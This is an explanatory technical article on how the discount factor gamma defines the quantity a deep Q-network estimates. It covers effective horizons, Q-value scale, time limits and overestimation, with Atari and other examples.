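# How the discount factor defines what a deep Q-value measures

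## Q-values, deep Q-networks and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply the weight of a reward by the discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay. One family of methods estimates a Q-value for every available action, which is the future reward to expect after taking it, with later rewards discounted by γ. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to estimate Q-values. Researchers at DeepMind introduced DQNs in 2013 and in 2015 published a version that learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen image. Because γ is part of the definition of a Q-value, two networks that learn the same game with different discount factors estimate different quantities and may rank the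 same actions differently.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

In the Atari 2600 game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, fires torpedoes at enemies, collects divers and surfaces for air, and scores points for hits and rescues. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treated this game and six others as decision problems of the same form. At each step the agent receives the screen image, chooses one joystick action from a fixed list, and collects a reward equal to the change in the score. The reward for a good move can come late, because a torpedo takes time to reach its target. In some games, thousands of steps separate an action from its result.

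The state is the information that determines what can happen next and how probable each outcome is. A single screen image is not enough, since it does not show which way a torpedo is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore define the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far, and in practice give the network the last four frames. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An episode is one run of the game from start to end. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together form a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

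The experimenter decides how long a step lasts. In most of these games, the agent chose an action every fourth frame and the emulator repeated it on the frames in between. The console draws 60 frames a second, so the agent made 15 decisions a second, and γ applies once per decision.

### The return and the Q-value

The undiscounted return is the plain sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode. Counted from the first step of Seaquest, it equals the final score. The discounted return gives less weight to later rewards:

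$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. Suppose the submarine hits three one-point targets, one immediately, one ten steps later and one a hundred steps later. The undiscounted return is 3. With γ = 0.99, the hits have weights of 1, 0.90 and 0.37, and the discounted return is 2.27. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.35 and nearly 0, and the discounted return drops to 1.35.

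The Q-value of a fixed policy π is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a, \text{ then } \pi\right]$$

The expectation averages over randomness in the game and any randomness in the policy. The subscript γ follows the notation in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020). Many papers omit it, which makes it easy to forget that the Q-value depends on γ as well as on the state, the action and the policy.

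The optimal Q-value, $Q^*_{\gamma}(s,a)$, is the largest Q-value that any policy can achieve for state $s$ and action $a$. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) gives the standard result that, in a finite MDP with a given γ, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy in every state. An agent that knew the optimal Q-values could follow such a policy by taking the action with the highest one in each state, a rule called the greedy policy.

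### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

Optimal Q-values satisfy an identity, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*_{\gamma}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*_{\gamma}(s',a')\right]$$

Here, $r$ is the reward that follows action $a$, and $s'$ is the next state. The maximum is the Q-value of the best action $a'$ in $s'$. Multiplying it by γ accounts for the one-step delay before the agent reaches $s'$. One multiplication is enough because the Q-value at $s'$ already discounts later rewards relative to $s'$.

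The equation can also be solved by starting from any set of guesses, replacing each guess with the right-hand side, and repeating. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is sure to work in a task that never ends if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, because the return then stays finite and the replacement step is a contraction. Each round shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so all starting points lead to the same answer. This argument fails at γ = 1, although the undiscounted return is still well defined in a game that is certain to end.

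Calculating the right-hand side takes the probability of every possible next state, which a player of Seaquest does not have. Q-learning uses single experiences instead. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, present it as the standard example of a method that estimates Q-values. Each update forms a target $y$ and then moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

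$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

The target is the reward the agent has just observed plus γ times its current estimate for the best action in the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. Suppose the old estimate is 2.0, the reward is 1, the best estimate at the next state is 1.5 and α is 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the target is 2.485 and the estimate rises to about 2.05. With γ = 0.5, the target is 1.75 and the estimate falls to 1.975.

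Because the target uses the maximum Q-value in the next state, the update estimates the value of acting greedily from that state on, whatever the agent does there. The agent can therefore learn about the greedy policy while trying other actions.

### The deep Q-network

A table with one entry per state and action suits small problems, but Atari games have far too many possible screens. A DQN replaces the table with a neural network. Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked four frames as the input. The input passed through two convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, and then a layer of 256 units. The network output one number for each action, with 4 to 18 actions depending on the game, so one pass gave estimates for all the actions.

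Training follows the Q-learning update, with a change of weights where the table had a change of entry. For each experience (state, action, reward, next state) the algorithm computes a target $y$ and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. If the episode ends at that step, $y$ is the reward alone. Otherwise

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

where $\theta^-$ stands for an older copy of the weights. This is a bootstrapped target, since it relies on the network's own estimate at the next state. In ordinary supervised learning the right answers stay fixed from the start, whereas here they shift as the network changes.

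Such moving targets can make training unstable, and earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had sometimes diverged. DQN reduces this instability in two ways. It stores past experiences in a replay buffer (the million most recent frames in 2013) and trains on random batches of 32. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so random sampling makes the experiences in a batch less alike. It also lets the algorithm use each experience more than once. The 2015 version added a target network, a separate copy of the weights that supplies $\theta^-$ and changes only at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between changes.

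The agent also has to explore to discover when an action it rates poorly is in fact good. Mnih and colleagues had it choose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed at 0.1. Otherwise it followed the greedy policy. They used the same network design and training settings for all seven games, except for the number of repeated frames in Space Invaders. They trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

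In a half-second stretch of Seaquest from the 2013 paper, the predicted value jumps when an enemy appears at the left of the screen, peaks when the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and drops back once the enemy has gone. The value rises before the agent scores, as expected of an estimate of future reward.

### The training objective and the reported score

The 2015 DQN used γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon (the delay beyond which rewards count for little) of about 100 steps, or under seven seconds of play. As van Seijen and colleagues point out, its published results were undiscounted game scores, with each game limited to five minutes. That limit goes back to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software for testing learning agents on Atari games and capped episodes at 18,000 frames. At four frames per decision, an episode can include 4,500 decisions,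 and a reward earned at the last one adds as much to the score as an equal reward earned at the first.

Two quantities are therefore in play. The update moves the network towards the policy with the highest discounted return, and the designer judges the result by the undiscounted return. Van Seijen and colleagues call the first the learning metric and the second the performance metric:

$$F_l(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\right], \qquad F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{h-1} r_i\right]$$

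The horizon $h$ is the number of steps in the evaluation. The discount in the learning update (here called the training discount) can differ from what Amit and colleagues call the evaluation discount, which the researcher uses to judge the policy. For the Atari scores, the evaluation discount is 1.

The 2013 experiments already tracked both the average total reward per episode and the highest predicted Q-value in each state, averaged over a fixed set of states. The average reward was noisy during training, while the average Q-value climbed smoothly. Mnih and colleagues took the Q-value curve as a more stable sign of progress. But that curve measured predicted discounted reward, and a rise in it does not guarantee a higher score.

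The same mismatch occurs outside Atari. According to *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021), agents in the simulated robot tasks of the MuJoCo physics engine are also usually trained with a discount of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, but are evaluated over 1,000 steps. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) thinks the difference may even be desirable, as a kind of test setting, but finds that it gets too little attention. He asks researchers to state both the training and evaluation discounts, and to use the same evaluation discount for all the algorithms they compare.

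On Atari, raising the training discount γ to 1 would not be enough to make a DQN's Q-values forecast the final score, because training can also change the rewards and end episodes early. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit all the games. As Castro observes, the agent then cannot tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes experiments in which a training episode ended at every lost life, while a test episode ran until all the lives had gone. A Q-value learned that way covers only the rewards up to the next lost life. Castro found that two common software libraries train like this by default and two others do not, and that the option can change results considerably.

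### Two roles for the discount factor

The literature uses γ in two ways. In the first, γ is part of the task definition. Castro notes that many works list it as a component of the MDP, beside the states and rewards. Amit and colleagues start from the view that specifying a task includes choosing how far ahead to plan, which γ usually expresses. In an example from Zhao, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, the agent has no reason to hurry, because its return is the same however long it takes. With γ below 1, each extra step reduces the return, so the best policy takes the fastest route. If the designer wants speed, the discounted return is the true objective, and the evaluation discount should equal the training discount.

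In its second job, γ is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the step size, and researchers choose whichever value produces the best undiscounted score. Van Seijen and colleagues describe it this way for tasks such as games, where discounting only avoids difficulties in optimizing the undiscounted sum of rewards. Zhao reports a common observation that a γ below 1 makes deep reinforcement learning markedly more stable, even when the goal involves no discounting. Some recent work sets γ by formula. *XQCfD* (2026), a method that speeds up learning with existing data and policies, uses 1 − 5/T for an episode of T steps, limited to between 0.95 and 0.995. This gives 0.99 for 500 steps and 0.995 for 1,000 or more.

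The best γ also depends on other choices, such as how the reward is defined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) used a variant of DQN to adjust a parameter of a search algorithm while it ran. It tested five values of γ with three reward definitions and measured success by how quickly the search finished. According to the paper, too low a γ makes an agent short-sighted, and γ = 1 can make learning unstable. Yet with one reward definition, 0.9998 and 1 were the two most robust settings on three of four problem sizes. With another, larger values of γ tended to give slower searches.

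Even when γ is tuned to raise the score, it still defines the objective, because the update aims at the best policy for whatever γ it contains. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) separates the two effects in WindyCliff, a simple navigation task. Sending the agent back to its starting point at random moments sped up learning and left the final policy unchanged. Changing γ did not affect the speed of learning but did change which policy was optimal. This result comes from one small task, and in deep networks γ clearly affects stability as well. By definition, though, a designer who lowers γ to stabilize training also changes the objective. This may reduce the undiscounted score, a loss that van Seijen and colleagues call the metric gap.

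## How γ sets the horizon and the scale of a Q-value

In a Q-value, a reward $k$ steps in the future has weight $\gamma^k$. For γ between 0 and 1, this weight shrinks as $k$ grows but never reaches zero, so a discounted return has no exact cutoff. Researchers still describe each γ by a single number of steps, called its horizon, which they calculate in several ways.

### How far ahead γ reaches

The usual measure is the sum of all the weights, $S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ Multiplying $S$ by γ gives the same series without its first term, so $S - \gamma S = 1$ and

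$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps at γ = 0.99, because the discount weights add up to the same total as 100 steps at full weight. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) treats the formula as a rule of thumb. It is a rough one, since a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, and more than a third of the total weight lies beyond that point.

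The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts for half as much as an immediate one. Solving $\gamma^k = 0.5$ gives $k = \ln 0.5 / \ln \gamma$, or about 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines a more flexible measure, the ε-effective horizon, as the shortest delay with at most a share ε of the total weight at or after it. The weights from delay $k$ onwards add up to $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, which is a share $\gamma^k$ of the total. The ε-effective horizon is therefore the smallest whole number $k$ for which $\gamma^k \le \varepsilon$, or $\ln \varepsilon / \ln \gamma$ rounded up. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, it is 299 steps, nearly three times the usual figure of 100.

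The table gives all three measures in decisions and in seconds of Atari play, at 15 decisions a second. The last column compares the effective horizon with a five-minute game of 4,500 decisions.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Delay that covers 95% of the weight | Effective horizon as a share of a five-minute game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 (0.7 s) | 6.6 (0.4 s) | 29 (1.9 s) | 0.2% |
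| 0.99 | 100 (6.7 s) | 69 (4.6 s) | 299 (20 s) | 2.2% |
| 0.997 | 333 (22 s) | 231 (15 s) | 998 (67 s) | 7.4% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 (67 s) | 693 (46 s) | 2,995 (200 s) | 22% |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) made this change on Atari in *Observe and Look Further*, and needed an extra loss term to keep training stable at 0.999. Their agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games, though it also learned from human demonstrations.

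Even with γ = 0.999, a Q-value is far from the undiscounted score, because a point 4,500 decisions away has a weight of only about 0.01. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* gives 1 − 1/T as the smallest γ that approximates an undiscounted sum over T steps, because a reward at the last step then keeps a weight of about 0.37. For a five-minute Atari game, which lasts 4,500 decisions, this γ is about 0.9998. The paper adds that raising γ this far rarely works in practice.

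Other conventions give the same γ a different horizon. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) sets γ = 1 − 2/(h+1) for a horizon of h steps, so that the discount weights have the same average delay as h equally weighted steps. By this formula, γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 199 steps rather than 100, so a stated horizon is hard to interpret without its formula.

These figures stay the same throughout a game, a special property of discounting by powers of γ. For an agent that instead adds up undiscounted rewards until a fixed end, Leike's formula gives a horizon that shrinks as the end approaches. It covers 95% of the remaining steps, which is 4,275 decisions at the start of a five-minute game and 15 when one second remains.

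### From decisions to seconds

The discount applies once per decision, so the horizon in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. Agents in *The Arcade Learning Environment* acted every fifth frame. At 60 frames a second, 100 decisions then take 8.3 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds for an agent that acts every fourth frame and 1.7 seconds for one that acts on every frame. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) tried frame skips of 8 and 30, at which 100 decisions take 13 and 50 seconds.

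Skipping frames therefore lets an agent look further ahead without changing γ. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes part of the benefit to the agent having fewer decisions to make over the task. But skipping frames also makes control coarser. With a frame skip of 30, the agent chooses only two actions a second, and *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* reports that this does not suit Breakout, a bat-and-ball game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) regard the time scale at which an agent acts as a choice of algorithm, and complain that papers do not report frame skipping consistently.

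A designer who cares about a particular stretch of physical time can work backwards from it. *Timescale Separation* concerns the control of an engine in which detonation waves run round a ring-shaped chamber, and it sets

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\Delta t}{T_h}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between decisions and $T_h$ the horizon in the same units. To keep a horizon of 6.7 seconds while acting on every Atari frame, γ would have to rise from 0.99 to 0.9975. The window then contains 400 decisions instead of 100. According to the paper this makes learning harder, because more actions compete for the credit for each outcome.

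OpenAI stated its horizons in seconds when it trained OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team game Dota 2. The system used a different algorithm from DQN, but γ has the same role in both. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives γ = 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the matching horizon as 840 seconds, in a game that lasts about 40 minutes on average. In a second training run, OpenAI raised the horizon from 180 seconds (γ ≈ 0.99926) to 360 seconds (γ ≈ 0.99963), and the system reached the skill of the original before the planned rise to 840 seconds.

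### The largest possible Q-value

The sum of the weights also limits the size of a Q-value. If no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in either direction, then

$$|Q^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s,a)| \le \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The first DQN clipped its rewards to between −1 and 1, so its correct Q-values cannot exceed 100 at γ = 0.99. With the same clipping, the limit is 10 at γ = 0.9, about 333 at γ = 0.997 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. An output of 50 would be an error at γ = 0.9, half the maximum at γ = 0.99 and a twentieth of the maximum at γ = 0.999.

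Only an agent that scored on every decision could reach the limit, but γ also changes the scale of Q-values in ordinary play. Suppose an agent scores one point every ten decisions forever, starting ten steps from now. Its Q-value is $\gamma^{10}/(1-\gamma^{10})$, which is 0.54 at γ = 0.9, 9.5 at γ = 0.99 and 99.5 at γ = 0.999, although the play is identical in all three cases. A graph of rising Q-values therefore cannot show which of two agents plays better if they trained with different discounts.

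The reward clipping of Mnih and colleagues fixes $R_{\max}$ only, and the factor 1/(1−γ) remains.

Multiplying a Q-value by 1 − γ removes the difference in scale. *Taylor Expansions* shows that a value equals the effective horizon times a weighted average of the rewards, in which a reward at delay $k$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. In the example, the rescaled values are 0.054, 0.095 and 0.0995, which approach the true scoring rate of 0.1 points per decision. Leike includes this factor in his definition of value, so rewards between 0 and 1 give values between 0 and 1. The rescaled values are similar in size, but each still averages rewards over a different stretch of the future.

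Leike also proves that removing every reward more than $n$ steps away changes a rescaled value by at most $\gamma^n$. At γ = 0.99, the values of two policies that act identically for the next 299 decisions can therefore differ by at most 5% of the maximum, or 5 points out of a possible 100 on the original scale. In a game where rewards are rare and typical Q-values are around 1, a much smaller difference can still determine which action has the highest Q-value.

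### A near reward against a far one

Suppose the agent must choose between two actions. One brings a reward of 1 after 10 steps, the other a reward of 5 after 200 steps, and taking either rules out the other. Their Q-values are

$$Q_{\text{near}} = \gamma^{10}, \qquad Q_{\text{far}} = 5\gamma^{200}$$

At γ = 0.99 these are about 0.90 and 0.67, so the greedy policy takes the near reward. At γ = 0.997 they are about 0.97 and 2.74, and it takes the far one. The order changes where $\gamma^{10} = 5\gamma^{200}$, so

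$$\gamma^{190} = \tfrac{1}{5}, \qquad \gamma = 5^{-1/190} \approx 0.9916$$

This corresponds to an effective horizon of about 119 steps. For any such pair of rewards, the switching point depends only on their ratio and the difference between their delays.

The action chosen at γ = 0.99 earns four fewer undiscounted points than the other action. This four-point difference is the metric gap in this small task. The action gap, the difference between the two Q-values, is 0.23 at γ = 0.99 and 1.77 at γ = 0.997. It is zero at the switching point, γ ≈ 0.9916, so even a small estimation error could decide the action when γ is near that value.

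The answer also depends on frame skipping and reward clipping. If the agent acted on every frame instead of every fourth one, the delays would be 40 and 800 steps and the switching point would move to about 0.9979. An agent with γ = 0.997 would then choose the near reward. With the reward clipping of the first DQN, the reward of 5 would count as 1, and the agent would choose the near reward at every γ between 0 and 1.

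Raising γ can switch the greedy policy's choice more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right-hand branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The value of this branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5, 4.5 at γ = 0.9, and zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The greedy policy takes the left-hand branch when γ is very low or very high. At intermediate values it takes the right-hand branch because it gives too little weight to the loss that comes one step after the gain.

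### Discounting as a constant risk of ending

For any MDP and policy, the Q-value is also the expected undiscounted sum of rewards in a modified copy of the MDP. The only change is that after each step, the episode ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does.

The agent collects the reward $R_{t+k+1}$ only if the episode survives $k$ draws, which happens with probability $\gamma^k$. Since the draws are independent of everything else, that reward contributes $\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+k+1}]$ to the expected total. If $N$ is the number of rewards the agent collects, then

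$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} R_{t+k+1}\right] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}[R_{t+k+1}] = Q^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s,a)$$

Bounded rewards and a γ below 1 keep the sum finite, so we can take the expectation term by term. The equality holds for every policy, state and action, so the optimal Q-values and the greedy policy are the same in both worlds. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) state this result in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* and credit it to Lattimore and Hutter (2011).

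If γ is the probability that the episode continues after each step, the effective horizon is the average number of rewards the agent collects, and the half-life is roughly the median. One episode in twenty continues past the delay that covers 95% of the weight. A DQN trained on Seaquest with γ = 0.99 learns the Q-values of a game that has a 1% chance of stopping after every decision, and so lasts 6.7 seconds on average. The hazard rate is the per-step risk that the episode ends before the agent collects a reward. Fedus and colleagues work in continuous time, where the rate is −ln γ, or 0.01005 for γ = 0.99.

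Discounting by γ gives the same expected return as leaving rewards undiscounted and ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step, but the distribution of returns differs. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after ten steps always has a discounted value of 0.904, whereas with random termination the agent receives 1 with probability 0.904 and otherwise nothing.

Real dangers in the game add to the imaginary risk that γ represents. If the submarine has a 1% chance of being lost at each decision and γ is 0.99, the chance of surviving both risks is 0.9801 per step, and the effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about 50. The effective horizon in a dangerous state is therefore shorter than the one in the table.

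Fedus and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the risk is known and constant. An agent that is uncertain about the risk should discount differently, for example hyperbolically.

### What a time limit does to the estimate

Training episodes often stop because time runs out, not because anything in the game has ended. The algorithm must then decide what the last state is worth. If it treats the time limit as a true end, the target is the final reward alone. If it bootstraps, the target includes γ times the estimated value of the state where the clock stopped. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that these are estimates of different quantities:

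$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(S_T)$$

The sum on the left includes only the rewards up to the time limit $T$. The expression on the right adds the value $v$ of the state reached at $T$, so it estimates the return of a task that continues past $T$.

Whether to treat a time limit as a true end depends on the task. If the designer wants the best result within a fixed time, the limit is a true end, but the agent must then be able to see how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which an agent can stay in place for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't see the time left doesn't know when that is, so the best it can do is stay put. If the task had no limit, the jump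 would be worth 1 − γ/(1−γ), so an agent with γ below 0.5 would jump at once and one with γ above 0.5 would stay.

If the agent cannot see the clock and the algorithm treats the limit as an end, its estimates match neither quantity. The same state sometimes comes just before the limit and sometimes well before it, and the learned value is an average of the two cases. Pardo and colleagues worked this out in a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move cost 1, γ was 0.99 and episodes lasted three steps. Next to the larger goal the learned value was 49, which is correct. Further away, a third of the updates treated the state as the end and two-thirds bootstrapped from the next cell:

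$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\bigl(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

For a cell two moves from the goal, this formula gives about 31. The true value is 47.5 if the agent has time to get there, and 0 if it has one step left, since staying put is then the best choice. The formula gives about 12 for a cell four moves away, although the agent can't reach the goal from there in a three-step episode. The agent always headed for the closest goal, even when it didn't have time to reach it. An agent that saw the remaining time went to the closest goal when it could reach it and otherwise stayed put. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to go for the most rewarding goal, which is the best policy without a limit.

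The distinction also mattered in larger tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in 200-step episodes using PPO, a policy-learning algorithm. With bootstrapping at the limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they showed the robot its remaining time and treated the limit as a true end, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gains distance but ends in a fall.

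In DQN, how often the agent reaches the time limit in a given state changes as its behaviour changes, so old experiences in the replay buffer become outdated. In a small grid task with tabular Q-learning, Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that large buffers damage learning. Bootstrapping at the limit removed almost all of the damage.

On Atari, treating the time limit as the end of the game usually has little effect, and Pardo and colleagues suggest that this is because agents rarely reach a five-minute limit. With $n$ decisions left, the error removes at most a share $\gamma^n$ of the maximum value. At γ = 0.99 this share exceeds 5% only in the last 20 of the 300 seconds, but at γ = 0.999 it does so in the last 200. Handling the time limit correctly therefore matters more when a designer raises γ to look further ahead.

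### γ as part of the question

A Q-value is a prediction about future reward, and the designer's choice of γ helps define what it predicts. Richard Sutton and co-authors made this idea explicit in 2011 with general value functions, which predict any chosen signal in place of the task's reward. Their robot architecture, Horde, learns many such predictions at once from a single stream of experience. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) defines each prediction by a sensor signal, a policy and a time scale γ. For the same sensor and policy, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 define two different predictions, each with its own correct value. A designer can define millions of predictions by combining signals, policies and time scales.

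White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and lets γ vary from one transition to the next. The environment consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities. A task on top of it specifies the rewards, the policies under consideration, how much each state matters, and a discount $\gamma(s,a,s')$ for each transition. If $\gamma_{t+1}$ is the discount on the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the return becomes

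$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} R_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2} R_{t+3} + \dots$$

If γ is the same on every transition, the return is the ordinary discounted return. Setting γ to 0 on one transition removes all later rewards from the return. DQN does this when an episode ends, where the target is the reward alone. Bootstrapping at a time limit keeps the ordinary γ on the last transition. Some Atari software ends a training episode at each lost life, which sets γ to 0 there even though the game continues. Machado and colleagues recommend treating only the end of the game as termination, partly because the lives signal is specific to certain games and of doubtful use.

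White's taxi example shows how the discount on one transition can change the policy. A taxi must fetch a passenger and deliver them. The reward is −1 for most steps, with extra penalties for turning that double once the passenger is aboard. Setting γ to 0 at the pickup makes fetching the passenger a separate task, so the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the fewest turns and has to turn more afterwards, for a total reward of −8. With γ = 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the penalties after the pickup count a little, so the taxi approaches from a better direction and the total improves to −7.7.

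Setting γ to 0 at a state instead of on a transition kept White's taxi from finishing its trip. She set γ to 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger aboard. Driving off and coming back then cut off all further penalties, for a return of −2.6. That was higher than the return for finishing the trip, so the taxi circled the pickup point forever. A constant γ should in theory find the same route as the soft cut of 0.1, but in White's tests with several constant values, the taxi did not get close enough to pick up or drop off the passenger. She blames numerical imprecision, since the small penalties for turning are hard to tell apart in a long sum of negative rewards.

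## What the trained network's output holds

A DQN outputs an estimate of the Q-value, which is the expected discounted return, and this estimate can be wrong. Researchers can test it by letting the agent play on and comparing the output with the return the agent then collects, discounted by the same γ as in training. On Atari, the outputs of a standard DQN are usually too high. The agent can still play well if the best action keeps the highest output, so the differences between the outputs in one state matter more than their overall level, though the choice of γ affects both.

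### Predicted and realized value

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) trained DQNs on 49 Atari games with γ = 0.99. At regular intervals, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest output in each state it visited. After training, they ran the best policy and averaged the discounted returns from the states it visited. If the outputs were accurate, the two averages would match at the end of training.

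In the six games that the paper plots, DQN's predictions ended well above the realized returns. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions rose so steeply that the curves need a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the overestimation began. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed overestimation in all 49 games, in varying amounts. It did not always hurt performance. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

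The main cause is the maximum in the bootstrapped target. Suppose the four actions in some state all have a true Q-value of 5, and the network outputs 4.8, 4.8, 5.1 and 5.3. These outputs are right on average, but the target uses the largest one, 5.3. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the largest of $m$ estimates exceeds the true value by an average of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

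which is 0.6ε for 4 actions and 0.89ε for 18. A second result holds wherever the errors come from. If all the actions have the same true value, and the estimates are right on average with a mean squared error of $C$, the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. In the example $C$ is 0.045, so this minimum is 0.12, and the actual excess is 0.3.

Double DQN, the method that the 2015 paper introduced, reduces the excess by choosing the next action with one set of weights and evaluating it with another:

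$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\bigr)$$

In Double DQN, the current weights θ pick the action, and the older copy $\theta^-$ supplies its value. If the current weights overrate an action and the older copy does not, the target does not contain the error. Double DQN's predictions came much closer to the realized returns than DQN's did. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

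Some overestimation remains, because the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured it on 57 games by comparing the network's outputs with the returns it achieved over whole test episodes. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it had scored 0 in the 2015 tests. They then trained two sets of Q-values on one shared network and used each set to evaluate the actions the other chose. This reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and raised the aggregate score by 31%.

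More accurate outputs did not always bring higher scores. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two entirely separate networks, overestimation fell so much that the outputs were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN dropped to 23%. Giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates further and made the scores much worse.

In some games a trained network's output closely follows the discounted return. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) plots both for agents that survived the full five minutes of Asterix and Asteroids. The curves matched for almost the whole episode, but the outputs were too high at the end. The time limit probably explains this. The measured return stops at five minutes, but a network that is not given the elapsed time estimates the return of a game that continues.

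### How errors build up as γ rises

The target contains γ times an earlier estimate, so an error in one state passes to the states before it. Suppose, for simplicity, that taking the maximum adds the same excess $b$ in every state. If the estimates are already too high by $e$, the next targets are too high by γ(e + b). The excess stops growing when

$$e = \gamma(e+b), \qquad e = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

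which is 9b at γ = 0.9, 99b at γ = 0.99 and 999b at γ = 0.999. The limit on true Q-values grows by about the same factor, so the excess stays roughly constant as a share of the largest possible value. But in games with rare rewards, true values are far below that limit.

If the network overestimated every Q-value by the same amount, the greedy policy would not change. In practice the errors differ between states and actions, and van Hasselt and colleagues point out that bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better.

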